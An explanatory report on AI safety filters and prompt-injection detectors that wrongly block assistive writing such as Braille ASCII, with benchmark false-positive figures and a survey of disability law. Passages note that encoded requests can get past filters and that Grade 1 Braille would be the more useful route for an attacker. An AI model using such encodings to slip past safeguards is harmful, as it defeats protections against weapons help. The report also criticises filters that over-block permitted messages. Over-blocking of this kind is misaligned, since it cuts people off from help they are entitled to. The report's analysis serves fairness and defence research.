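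NSFW-T is a small filter with a high error rate even on standard English, so its error rates don't apply to a leading chatbot. Other filters also produced different results from NSFW-T. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, detected less harmful content in African American and Jamaican English than in standard English.

### Detectors that misjudge harmless data

A study of AI agents shows that the form of a text can strongly affect false positives. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email search or a calendar, to carry out a task. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as the description of a calendar event. Some developers therefore run a small classifier over everything the tools return and discard whatever it flags.

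In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these detectors. Liu ran the correct tool calls listed for each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated tasks for agents. No attacker or language model was involved, so every output was certain to be harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 customer-service tasks in τ-bench. For comparison, Liu also used 7,504 passages from business emails, educational web pages and README files, which describe software projects.

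The table shows what share of harmless text six of the detectors flagged and how many tasks they would have stopped, assuming one flagged output stops a task.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
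| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |

False-positive rates for tool outputs range from zero to over 90 percent, though the top of that range comes from JasperLS, which flagged nearly everything. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 66.9 percent of the τ-bench outputs. Anyone who had tested it only on prose would have expected few false positives. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, with many false positives on ordinary text and almost none on tool outputs.

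Liu found that detectors' false positives on ordinary text didn't predict their false positives on tool outputs. Results on one set of tool outputs better predicted results on the other set, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean that the detectors ranked in the same order on both.

The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard scored a record 1.00 when its only message was "Password updated." When Liu stripped the markup from README files, PIGuard's false-positive rate on them fell from 24.6 to 5.6 percent. Removing the field names from AgentDojo records cut the rate from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, and PIGuard still caught about as many real injections at the same threshold. This is good evidence that form alone can cause false positives, because the content stayed the same in both experiments.

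The table also shows how quickly false positives add up. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 percent of AgentDojo outputs but would have stopped 69.1 percent of the tasks, since most tasks need several outputs. False positives would also add up over a chatbot conversation. If a filter had a 10 percent chance of blocking each message from a Braille user, and the chances were independent, about 65 percent of ten-message conversations would include at least one block.

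### How much of this applies to assistive writing

Liu's percentages don't apply directly to disabled users. None of the test material was in Braille or came from a communication aid, and the detectors were designed to find planted instructions rather than harmful requests. The study does show that a low false-positive rate on ordinary prose can't replace a test on text in another form. That should hold for Braille, which looks at least as different from ordinary prose as a database record does.

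It is harder to predict which filters would do badly, because a filter's training data may not show how often it will wrongly flag a given form of text. Liu's audits of training data suggest that detectors catch attacks best in material whose form resembles their training examples. That resemblance may also reduce false positives. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on agent-style material, fits that pattern, but Prompt Guard 2 did equally well and its documentation mentions no such training. A filter trained without Braille could therefore flag all of it or none of it.

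These detectors could affect Braille readers directly in one case, when a user asks an agent to open and summarise a Braille book. The agent receives the book's text as a tool output, so a detector that flagged the Braille would keep the book from the agent, even if the user had typed the request in plain English. Nobody has published a test of this.

A low false-positive rate on Braille wouldn't necessarily show that a filter handles Braille well either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two text-only filters that blocked none of 300 inputs sent through one channel, although 100 were harmful. The same filters separated harmful from harmless inputs well when these arrived as text. Their false-positive rate in the other channel was zero only because they blocked nothing there. The same could happen with Braille if a filter couldn't read it and had no rule against it.

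### A test with unusual formats

Few published tests change the form of harmless requests and report how many of them a filter then flags. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a detector for messages that combine a picture and text. The detector learns what harmless messages look like, then learns to recognise artificial departures from them. One kind of departure is a harmless request placed inside a template like those attackers use.

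Jing and colleagues tested whether SelfGuard wrongly flagged messages that were merely unusual. They rewrote harmless picture questions by adding instruction-style openings, making them longer, or requiring several steps of reasoning. SelfGuard wrongly flagged 20.18 percent of the rewritten questions, while five other detectors wrongly flagged between 26.61 and 39.91 percent. Jing and colleagues don't give separate rates for the three changes, so we can't tell which caused the most false positives.

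Another test used three sets of 218 harmless messages, each sharing one feature with attacks. SelfGuard flagged 6.88 percent of the messages that tested format by asking the model to play a role or answer in a set style, 18.35 percent of those with alarming words, and 3.67 percent of those whose picture and text matched only loosely. JailDAM, a rival detector, flagged 33.95, 81.65 and 30.27 percent of the same three sets. Both detectors flagged messages more often for alarming words than for format, which partly supports the emphasis XSTest and OR-Bench place on vocabulary.

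But "format" here means role-play instructions in ordinary English, a much milder change than Braille or phonetic spelling. Jing and colleagues also tested XSTest questions displayed as pictures, varying the fonts, colours and sizes and covering parts of the text. SelfGuard almost always gave harmful pictures higher scores than harmless ones. Jing and colleagues report no false-positive rate for that test, and a good ranking doesn't show how many harmless pictures would score above a company's chosen threshold.

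### The case for accepting some false positives

Companies have good reason to publish an overall rate, because it describes the burden on most users. At 0.05 percent that burden is small, since someone who sent ten messages a day would be blocked about once every 200 days. The true false-positive rate may be even lower. Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as a rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, so it would also count any real attacks that were flagged.

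A developer could also reasonably accept some unnecessary blocks in return for protection against a severe threat. Anthropic's filter is meant to stop people from getting help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, whereas a false positive usually means someone has to rephrase a message. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system and found one serious weakness.

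Reducing false positives can also weaken a filter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added harmless OR-Bench prompts to the training data of seven detectors. One detector then caught 41 percent of attacks, down from 73 percent. But another detector's false-positive rate on such prompts fell from 55 to 26 percent, and it still caught 99 percent of attacks.

Anthropic has already reconsidered this balance for users who ask about biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. It continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Biology questions are presumably common enough for a company to notice when it blocks too many of them, but Braille messages may be too rare for that.

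A low average false-positive rate means a low burden for most users, but a small group can still have every message blocked. If Braille were 1 message in 100,000, blocking all of it would barely change the average. The average also counts every block equally. Someone who loses 1 message in 2,000 can rephrase it, but someone who loses every message can't use the service. Rewriting a blocked message also takes far longer for someone who types 5 words a minute than for someone who types quickly.

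The argument from severity justifies accepting some false positives, but it doesn't show that blocking Braille makes anyone safer. That would require the blocks to stop attacks that the filter would otherwise miss. If 1,000 of 100 million messages were in Braille, a filter that flagged 0.05 percent of the rest would flag about 50,000 messages, and blocking all the Braille would add 1,000 more. A defender of the filter could argue that this increase is small enough to accept.

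A defender could also argue that, however few harmless Braille messages there are, many attackers might switch to Braille if they learned that it passed unchecked. This is the best argument against exempting Braille from the filter, but its strength depends on how well the model reads the text. In BrailleBench, Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well with Grade 1 Braille ASCII as with print but much worse with Grade 2, so an exemption for Grade 1 would be more useful to an attacker. The threat is a good reason to check the content of Braille messages, but it justifies blocking all of them only if the filter has no workable way to read them.

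## When could blocking assistive writing break United States law?

Suppose a blind customer uses a portable Braille device to write notes about a faulty coat, then pastes them into the support chatbot of the clothing chain that sold it. The notes are in Braille ASCII, and a safety filter blocks them. The chain rents both the filter and the model behind the chatbot from an AI company.

Three sets of federal rules could apply. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 bars discrimination against disabled people by state and local governments (Title II) and by businesses open to the public (Title III). Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers organisations that receive federal money. The ADA regulations contain no specific rule about safety filters, so the outcome depends on how their general rules apply.

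### Who has to comply

The customer should have no trouble showing a disability, because the Title III regulations treat blindness as virtually always qualifying. Help from assistive technology doesn't count against a person, so the customer still qualifies even if a screen reader lets them use most websites.

Cerebral palsy is on the same list, which would help many people who use AAC devices. The regulations also name dyslexia as an impairment, and they recognise that someone with a learning disability may do well academically but spend far more time or effort on reading and writing. A customer with dyslexia may still have to show how much it limits them.

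| Law | Who has to comply | A chatbot it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| ADA, Title II | State and local governments | A city's chatbot for parking fines |
| ADA, Title III | Private operators of places open to the public | The clothing chain's support chatbot |
| Section 504 | Recipients of federal money, such as hospitals, clinics and universities | A clinic's appointment chatbot |

One organisation can fall under more than one law, as a public hospital with federal grants does. Title II and Section 504 are also similar in substance. The eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Discriminatory Practices* forbids recipients of federal money from excluding people "on the basis of handicap", and the Department of Justice explains that Title II essentially extends this ban to governments that receive none.

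### Businesses that exist only online

Title III applies to anyone who owns, leases or operates a "place of public accommodation", such as a shop or a hotel. Courts disagree about whether a business without physical premises can count as one.

Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, describes a man's lawsuit against GoDaddy, which registers domain names and hosts websites, over his account and the deletion of his nonprofit's website. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed his ADA claim because GoDaddy has no physical place that customers visit. In the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, Title III of the ADA covers a website only if it has a connection, or nexus, to such a place.

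A day later, a federal court in Florida ruled for a blind man who had sued a clothing store over its website. The court treated the website as an "intangible barrier" to the physical store and required little proof of a connection between them. But this was a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't contest the case, so it is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. Other courts have gone further. In *National Association of the Deaf v. Netflix* (2012), a federal court in Massachusetts let a claim over missing captions go ahead against a streaming service that customers use only online.

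The clothing chain's chatbot handles complaints about goods sold in its shops, so the customer could probably show a nexus even in Pennsylvania. A retailer with no shops could rely on the GoDaddy ruling there, as could an AI company that offers a chatbot directly to the public and has no premises for customers. The same filter could therefore expose a retailer with shops to a Title III claim but not the company that built the filter.

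This dispute doesn't arise for a city's chatbot, because Title II covers government services whether or not they are offered at a physical location. It also doesn't arise under Section 504, where coverage depends on federal funding.

The customer must also show a real interest in using the service again. Nakata reports that a federal court in New York ruled against Fernandez, a blind man who sued a leather-goods company because its website didn't work with his screen reader. The court found that he was "merely a 'tester'" with no real plan to return, since the company had never sold the Brazilian leather he said he wanted. Nakata objects that a blind shopper can't find out what a company sells without searching its website. Florida's courts seem to require much less and may accept a statement that the person intends to return "in the near future".

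Someone with a faulty coat and an unanswered complaint has an obvious reason to go back to the chatbot. An advocate who pasted Braille into fifty chatbots to see which ones blocked it would have a harder time showing such a reason in New York, even though testing many chatbots would be a better way to find the problem.

### The clothing chain or the AI company?

The chain can't avoid responsibility just because another company runs the filter. Title III bars a business from denying service to disabled people "directly, or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". Under the regulations, this protects the customers of the business that makes the arrangement, in this case the chain. The Department of Justice's Title II regulations contain the same wording for governments.

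The customer might also be able to sue the AI company, but this is less certain. Title III covers those who own, lease or operate the place of public accommodation, and renting out software doesn't clearly count as operating a shop. The customer could argue that the AI company operates part of the shop's service because its filter determines which complaints get through. Title III's wording seems to favour the AI company, but the customer may not need to sue it if a court can order the chain to change its chatbot.

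Landlords and tenants are both answerable to a disabled customer, but their lease can settle which of them has to make the building accessible. The rule that allows this doesn't mention software suppliers. Still, the chain could write similar terms into its contract, such as access to records of blocked messages or a deadline for fixing a filter that blocks Braille.

Small organisations may struggle to get such terms. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) cites a National Association of Counties survey in which officials warned that ensuring contractors' web content is accessible may be hard. Only 18 counties answered, so the survey shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Even without special terms, the chain could set its own software to retry blocked messages on another model,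 as Anthropic suggests to developers.

### Does the filter screen out disabled people?

The most important rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), at 28 CFR 36 for businesses and 28 CFR 35 for governments.

| Rule | Businesses (Title III) | Governments (Title II) |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria that screen out disabled people, unless necessary | 36.301(a) | 35.130(b)(8) |
| Legitimate safety requirements allowed | 36.301(b) | 35.130(h) |
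| No methods of administration with a discriminatory effect | 36.204 | 35.130(b)(3) |
| Reasonable changes to policies | 36.302(a) | 35.130(b)(7) |
| Effective communication | 36.303 | 35.160 |

The customer's most direct claim is that the filter is an eligibility criterion that "screens out or tends to screen out" disabled people. Justice Department guidance posted on Corada, a website about accessibility rules, gives the example of accepting only a driving licence as identification from people who pay by cheque. This excludes people whose sight is too poor for a licence, even though the rule doesn't mention disability and another form of photo identification would work as well. Likewise, a chatbot rule that allows only print excludes someone whose notes are in Braille, even if it doesn't refer to blindness.

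The chain could respond that the filter screens text regardless of who sends it. It would block a sighted teacher who pasted the same Braille, and would pass most messages from blind customers, because a screen reader normally turns Braille typing into print before the customer sends it. These facts complicate the claim but don't defeat it. The rule protects "an individual with a disability" as well as whole classes of disabled people, so the customer doesn't have to show that the filter stops most blind people. Evidence that it regularly blocks Braille would still strengthen the claim.

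A court might decide that a text filter isn't an eligibility criterion, since the customer can still send a different message. The customer could then rely on the ban on standards, criteria or "methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating. This rule is broader and doesn't require intent, so it wouldn't matter that the filter's designers had never thought about Braille. It has no exception for safety, but the regulations give specific provisions priority over general ones, so the chain could argue that the allowance for safety requirements applies here too.

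Both claims would probably be harder for a customer with dyslexia to win, because a filter that blocks an occasional misspelled message is less clearly a barrier than one that blocks Braille every time.

### Is the filter a legitimate safety requirement?

Title III allows "legitimate safety requirements that are necessary for safe operation". These requirements must be based on actual risks, not on speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people. Title II has almost the same rule.

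A safety requirement can be lawful even though it excludes some disabled people. A Justice Department manual, also on Corada, gives the example of a county that requires everyone in its scuba class to pass a swimming test. The county may do so if it can show that people need to swim to take part safely. The link to safety was less obvious in *Matheis v. CSL Plasma* (2019), where a plasma donation centre turned away anyone who used a service animal to manage anxiety. According to a summary by ILRU, a centre for research on independent living, the Third Circuit confirmed that plasma centres may set safety standards, but only ones that address an actual risk.

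The chain has a serious argument that disguised requests are a real risk. Such requests have got past prominent filters, and a model that reads Grade 1 Braille ASCII as well as Claude Opus 4.8 does might give a useful answer to one written that way. The risk extends to a shop's chatbot if it runs on a general-purpose model, because an attacker can ask it about subjects unrelated to what the shop sells.

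The chain could add that its filter isn't based on stereotypes about blind people. The filter treats Braille like Base64 or any other encoding, no matter who sends it, just as the scuba class gives everyone the same test.

The customer's best reply is that the block isn't "necessary". A swimming test measures an ability that keeps a diver alive, but the use of Braille has no bearing on whether a message is dangerous. The chain could use free software to translate the message into print, then run its ordinary filter on the translation. This would let through a complaint about a coat and still catch a readable question about weapons. The customer could also argue that evidence about other encodings is a poor guide to Braille.

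The chain would no doubt point out that back-translation software makes mistakes, and that an attacker might write Braille that the software garbles but the model still understands. That is a good reason to stop or recheck messages that don't turn into readable text, but not to stop messages that do.

The regulations require an actual risk but not a past attack, so the chain could gather evidence by testing its own chatbot. It could turn off the filter, send harmful requests in Braille, and count how many the model answered usefully. If the model misread nearly all the Grade 2 requests, the chain would have little reason to block Grade 2. If the model answered most of the Grade 1 requests, that would show a risk, but the chain would still have to explain why translating the messages first wouldn't be enough.

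A shop would probably find it hard to defend a filter that blocks all Braille, but much easier to defend one that blocks only text it can't translate. These predictions are based on the wording of the regulations, and a court could disagree. Swimming tests and plasma donation have little in common with encoded text, and a judge worried about weapons might defer to the AI company's view of the danger.

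A separate defence, "direct threat", lets a business exclude a person who poses a significant risk to others. The business must first assess that individual, including how severe and likely the harm is and whether a change of policy would reduce it. The chain would have a weaker case under this defence because an automatic block on Braille does not assess the customer.

### What the chain may have to change

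Even if the filter is lawful in general, the chain may have to make an exception. Title III requires reasonable modifications to policies when disabled people need them to use a service, unless the business shows that the change would "fundamentally alter" what it offers. The chain could translate Braille before filtering it, send blocked messages to a slower check, or pass them to a human agent. None of these changes would fundamentally alter customer support. Switching off every safety check might, but the customer doesn't need that to use the service.

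The regulations bar a business from giving disabled customers an unequal benefit, so sending Braille messages to a weaker model could be unlawful if its answers were noticeably worse. A human agent would have to be about as useful as the chatbot, and might not be if the chatbot is available overnight and the agent starts at nine. The chain also couldn't charge the customer extra for changes that the law requires.

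Making an exception only for customers who prove they are blind would also be risky. The Title III regulations forbid businesses from demanding documents before admitting a service animal or selling a ticket for accessible seating, and the manual on Corada tells governments not to make unnecessary inquiries. Those rules don't mention chatbots, but the chain could avoid the risk by reading Braille from anyone who sends it.

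The duty of effective communication is a less certain basis for a claim. Businesses must provide "auxiliary aids and services" where disabled people need them to communicate, and the regulations list Braille materials, Braille displays and screen readers as examples. Those examples are ways to get visual information to blind people, whereas this customer is trying to send information to the shop. But the duty is wider than the list, because it covers communication "with" disabled people, and the right aid depends partly on the method of communication the person uses.

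The business has the final choice of method, as long as it works. The chain could ask the customer to type the complaint instead, which would be easy for many Braille users, but this customer would have to write the notes again or find a program to convert them. A telephone line could also work for many blind people, but not for someone who is both deaf and blind.

Whatever the chain chooses must be timely and protect the customer's privacy and independence. The chain couldn't require the customer to bring a sighted friend to read the notes aloud, because Title III doesn't let a business make disabled people supply their own interpreters.

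A city would have less freedom than a shop to choose which aid it offers. Under Title II, a government must give "primary consideration" to the aid a disabled person requests, according to Corada's *Section 35.160 Communications*. A resident who asked a city to accept Braille would therefore have a stronger claim than the chain's customer, though the city could still offer another method if it had a good enough reason.

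The regulations already require any automated system that a business uses to receive and direct telephone calls to work in real time with text telephones and relay services, where an operator or a program passes messages between text and speech. The business must also answer relay calls the same way it answers other calls. An AI agent that answers a shop's telephone would probably have to meet this rule, so a filter that cut off relay calls because of their unusual wording could break it. The rule doesn't apply to typed chat, but it shows that regulators have treated it as a form of exclusion when an automated system can't handle assistive communication.

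The chain could refuse to provide an aid if doing so would be an "undue burden", meaning significant difficulty or expense. A large company would find this hard to argue because translation software is available for free, although connecting it to the chatbot and testing it would cost some money. A small shop that buys a ready-made chatbot might be unable to change the filter at any reasonable price. The shop would still have to provide an alternative if one existed, such as an email address that a person checks.

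Governments face a stricter procedure when they claim that making a service accessible would be an undue burden. The head of the organisation, or someone they appoint, must consider all the resources available and give written reasons, so a city couldn't leave the decision to its software supplier. The government also has the burden of proof.

### Why web accessibility standards don't settle the matter

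Companies often use the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) to judge whether a website is accessible. The guidelines mostly concern the interface, and require, for example, text descriptions of images and controls that people can work from a keyboard. A chat window can meet all these requirements and work with a customer's screen reader, even if a filter blocks every Braille message the customer sends.

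WCAG may affect what that notice contains. Version 2.1 defines an input error as information from the user that the system doesn't accept, which could plausibly include a blocked message. If so, the chatbot would have to describe the error in text and suggest a correction if one is known, unless the suggestion would endanger security. A notice such as "This message looks encoded, so please send it in print" might satisfy the guidelines, which don't require the chatbot to accept the Braille.

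Most current lawsuits also concern the interface. According to the *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) from Accessibility.com, plaintiffs filed 160 federal suits over website accessibility that month. In a closer review of 92 of them, 96 percent alleged that the website didn't work with screen readers. An expert can often demonstrate this fault by inspecting the page, but a suit over blocked Braille would need evidence from the filter itself, such as the label on the reply or the AI company's records.

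Meeting WCAG doesn't remove the ADA's general duties, and Title III has no rule requiring private businesses to meet WCAG. According to the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the department began work on web rules for both governments and businesses in 2010, separated the two projects in 2015 and withdrew its proposals in 2017. It resumed work on the rule for governments in 2023 and completed it in 2024.

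### The postponed deadlines

The 2024 rule requires governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, the middle of its three levels. It covers web content and mobile apps that a government provides directly or through a contractor, so it presumably covers a supplier's chatbot on a city website. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a nearly identical rule under Section 504 for organisations that receive its funds. In April and May 2026, the two departments each postponed their deadlines by a year.

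| Who has to comply | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with populations of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| Health department recipients with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| Health department recipients with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

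The Department of Justice explained that it had overestimated both the staff available to governments and what the technology could do. It wrote that generative AI can't yet reliably repair inaccessible content on a large scale. It acknowledged that the delay would force some disabled people to request accessible documents and wait for them.

The National Federation of the Blind sued both departments over the postponements on 21 May, according to Jenkins and Vu (2026), lawyers who follow Title III cases. They report that the Federation called the decisions arbitrary and capricious, a standard ground for asking a court to overturn a federal rule.

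The rule for governments could change again. In August, Nakata found it still on the Justice Department's agenda, with an entry about possibly extending the deadlines further and easing some requirements. In November, North Country Now's *Many big-city websites still have accessibility barriers as 2027 deadline nears* (2026) still described the 2027 deadline as approaching.

The health department's commitment to its disability rules is also in doubt. According to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026), the department joined several states that were suing it in asking a court to strike out part of a disability regulation. That part covers care in the community rather than in institutions, so the request doesn't directly affect the web deadlines.

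The Department of Justice states in its postponement that Title II requires governments to make their online services accessible even before the deadline for meeting WCAG. If a city's chatbot blocked a resident's Braille message this month, the resident could bring a claim without waiting for April 2027.

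## What do other countries' laws and accessibility standards require?

If the clothing chain also has customers in Paris, Manchester and Toronto, its chatbot may have to satisfy several other sets of rules. A United Nations treaty that mentions Braille underlies many of them.

### The UN Convention

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* defines "communication" to include Braille and "augmentative and alternative modes, means and formats". Article 21 protects the freedom to receive and impart information, so it covers blind people who write Braille as well as those who read it.

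The definition doesn't mention unusual spelling, so someone with dyslexia would probably rely instead on the ban on discrimination. The ban covers any exclusion, intended or not, with the "purpose or effect" of denying disabled people equal rights. It also covers refusing a reasonable accommodation, which the Convention defines as a change that a disabled person needs in a particular case and that doesn't impose "a disproportionate or undue burden". Translating a customer's Braille before filtering it could be a reasonable accommodation.

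Article 21 of the Convention requires governments to accept and facilitate Braille and AAC "in official interactions". The Convention doesn't define that phrase. It probably covers a message to a city's chatbot about a parking fine, but probably not a complaint to a shop about a coat. Governments need only urge private companies to offer accessible services, although Article 4 also requires governments to take appropriate measures against discrimination by private enterprises.

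The Convention binds states, not companies, so the chain's customer would normally need a national law to sue the chain. The treaty has 194 parties, according to Langtree's *UN CRPD Ratification Status by Country* (2014, updated November 2026). It took effect for the United Kingdom in 2009, Canada in 2010 and the European Union in 2011, according to *Convention on the rights of persons with disabilities* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database.

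The United States signed the Convention in 2009 but has never ratified it, because a Senate vote in 2012 fell short of the two-thirds majority needed. By signing, it agreed only to avoid acting against the treaty's purpose. Langtree also lists 110 parties, including Britain and Canada, to a separate protocol that lets people complain to a UN committee after they have tried every remedy available in their own country.

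### The European Accessibility Act

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, sets common rules for businesses, and each member state writes those rules into its own law. It has applied to the following consumer services since 28 June 2025. The Act doesn't mention chatbots, so the second column gives illustrations.

| Service | A chatbot the Act would probably cover |
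|---|---|
| Online shopping | One that helps a customer choose and buy a coat |
| Consumer banking | One that explains a loan or arranges a payment |
| E-books and reading software | One built into a reading app |
| Air, bus, rail and water transport, except most local and regional services | One on an airline's website that reports delays |
| Electronic communications, such as telephone services | One that helps a customer place a call |
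| Access to television and video | One that searches a programme guide |

*Digital Fairness Act Series*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, states that companies using chatbots with consumers must consider accessibility under the Act. The Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a listed service, and Freshfields' *Inclusivity by design* explains that lawyers must examine each online service's purpose and function to decide whether it qualifies.

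The Act may not cover the complaint about the coat, because it defines e-commerce as an online service provided "with a view to concluding a consumer contract", and this customer has already bought the coat in a shop. The customer could reply that the same chatbot also sells coats, so the chain has to make the whole chatbot accessible. Similarly, selling a subscription to a general-purpose chatbot is e-commerce, but a subscriber who asks for help with homework isn't trying to conclude a contract.

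The chain must still comply with the Act if it rents its filter, because a business that subcontracts part of a service remains responsible for accessibility. Freshfields notes that the Act also covers providers based outside the EU that offer services there, and AbilityNet's *FAQs about the EAA* gives British businesses the same warning. Service providers with fewer than ten staff are exempt if their annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million.

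Even where the Act applies, it doesn't clearly require a chatbot to accept Braille. Websites and apps must be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust", which mostly concerns what the service presents and how customers operate it. A fallback provision requires at least one way to use a service without sight. The chain could argue that it meets both requirements, since a blind customer with a screen reader can type the complaint in print.

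The customer's best argument comes from the rules for particular services, including online shops. These rules require "functions, practices, policies and procedures" that address disabled people's needs and work with assistive technologies. A portable Braille device is an assistive technology, and a filter that blocks the files it produces is arguably a policy that doesn't work with it.

Online shops and banks must also make their security functions accessible. The Act lists security alongside identification and payment, so the term probably means steps such as logging in, but a court could interpret it to include a safety filter. The Act is more explicit about e-books, whose copy protection must not block accessibility features. In that case EU lawmakers put access ahead of a protective measure, but piracy is a much smaller danger than help with weapons.

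The European Disability Forum's *Accessibility Requirements* adds that businesses will have to offer more than one way to contact them. An email address could therefore help the customer even if the chatbot still blocked Braille.

A business doesn't have to meet a requirement that would fundamentally alter its service or impose a disproportionate burden. To use this exception, it must make its own assessment, keep a record for five years, inform the authorities and reassess the burden at least every five years. The European Union describes a disproportionate burden as an excessive organisational or financial burden, and rules out "lack of priority, time or knowledge" as a reason. A chain therefore couldn't claim the exception on the grounds that its supplier had never thought about Braille.

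The risk that people will use Braille to ask about weapons doesn't fit this exception well either, because it is a danger to the public rather than a cost to the business. The chain could argue that a chatbot without a working filter would be a fundamentally different service, but it could keep the filter by translating Braille before the filter checks it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly relies on existing accessibility rules. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to comply with the Accessibility Act and an earlier directive on public-sector websites and apps. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and the notice must be accessible.

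A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those rules were due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the duty to tell people about AI was not postponed.

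| Accessibility duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Accessible notice that the user is dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

A shop's support chatbot would not normally be high-risk, so only the duty to provide an accessible notice would apply. A system that helps a government decide who receives a benefit would be high-risk, and from December 2027 its provider would also have to meet the accessibility requirements. But the AI Act has no rule of its own about Braille messages, so the uncertainty about the Accessibility Act would remain.

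The AI Act also gives companies a reason to filter. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with chemical or biological weapons. A company could cite this duty to defend its filter, but the article doesn't require companies to block encoded text.

### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public in England, Scotland and Wales, paid or free. A service doesn't need a link to physical premises to be covered. An AI company that offers a chatbot directly to the British public could therefore face a claim that would fail in some American courts.

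Section 19 covers indirect discrimination. The customer would have to show that the chain applies a general rule, here a block on encoded text, and that the rule puts blind people at a particular disadvantage. The chain would again argue that most blind customers never meet the filter, and the customer could reply that blind people are far more likely than others to have notes in Braille.

A claim under section 15, for discrimination arising from disability, might be easier because it needs no comparison between groups. Section 15 applies when a business treats someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability. Here, the filter blocked the customer's notes because they were in Braille, and they were in Braille because the customer is blind.

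The chain has a defence to this claim if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. The defence would be hard to maintain once the customer had complained, but easier against a customer with dyslexia who hadn't mentioned it, since many people without dyslexia make the same spelling mistakes.

The chain can defeat either claim by proving that the block is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Preventing help with weapons is a legitimate aim. Whether the block is proportionate depends on how well it serves that aim, how much it harms disabled people, and whether a less harmful measure would work. As in the United States, the chain would have to explain why it couldn't translate the notes before filtering them.

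The Act also requires a business to make reasonable adjustments when its practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, meaning one that is more than minor or trivial. Service providers have to anticipate what disabled people in general may need, so the chain shouldn't wait for its first complaint about Braille. It can't charge the customer for an adjustment, but it doesn't have to change the fundamental nature of its service.

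This duty has no separate defence of proportionate means. Security matters only in deciding whether a particular change is reasonable. Translation or a check by staff would probably be reasonable. These are predictions from the wording of the Act, not from decided cases about chatbots.

### Canada's standard for AI

A Canadian standard describes the problem more directly than any of these laws. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. It distinguishes this harm from biased data because representing everyone proportionally in the data doesn't solve it.

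For example, if 1 message in 100,000 were in Braille, a representative collection of a million messages would contain only ten Braille messages. A developer who trained a filter on that collection would have represented Braille users in exact proportion but included almost no Braille.

The next table applies the most relevant clauses to the chain.

| Clause | What it asks for | What the chain would do |
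|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Disabled people can use and benefit from AI equitably | Give customers with Braille notes a working way to get help |
| 11.1.3 | Separate performance results for disabled people | Report how the filter treats them, not just its overall block rate |
| 11.2.1 | Risk assessments that don't rest only on the majority | Count the harm to Braille users even if it barely affects the average |
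| 11.2.6 | Informed consent and an equivalent alternative before AI-assisted decisions | Explain the filter and offer another route |
| 12.6.3 | Paid testing by disabled people before an organisation uses an AI system | Pay Braille readers to test the chatbot before launch |
| 12.8.2 | A public registry of harms and reported barriers | Record that the filter blocked Braille |
| 12.11 | Access to a human decision or human supervision | Let someone with relevant expertise review the block |
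| 12.12 | A timely response to feedback, with a way to appeal | Acknowledge the complaint and give a date for dealing with it |
| 12.13.3 | A halt when a system no longer meets accessibility criteria | Stop using the system until the barrier is gone |

Clause 12.11 requires the alternative to be comparable in availability, cost and convenience. An email address that staff check once a week would be a poor substitute for an instant chatbot. Clause 12.12 also calls for a way to complain anonymously, which a customer could use to report a block.

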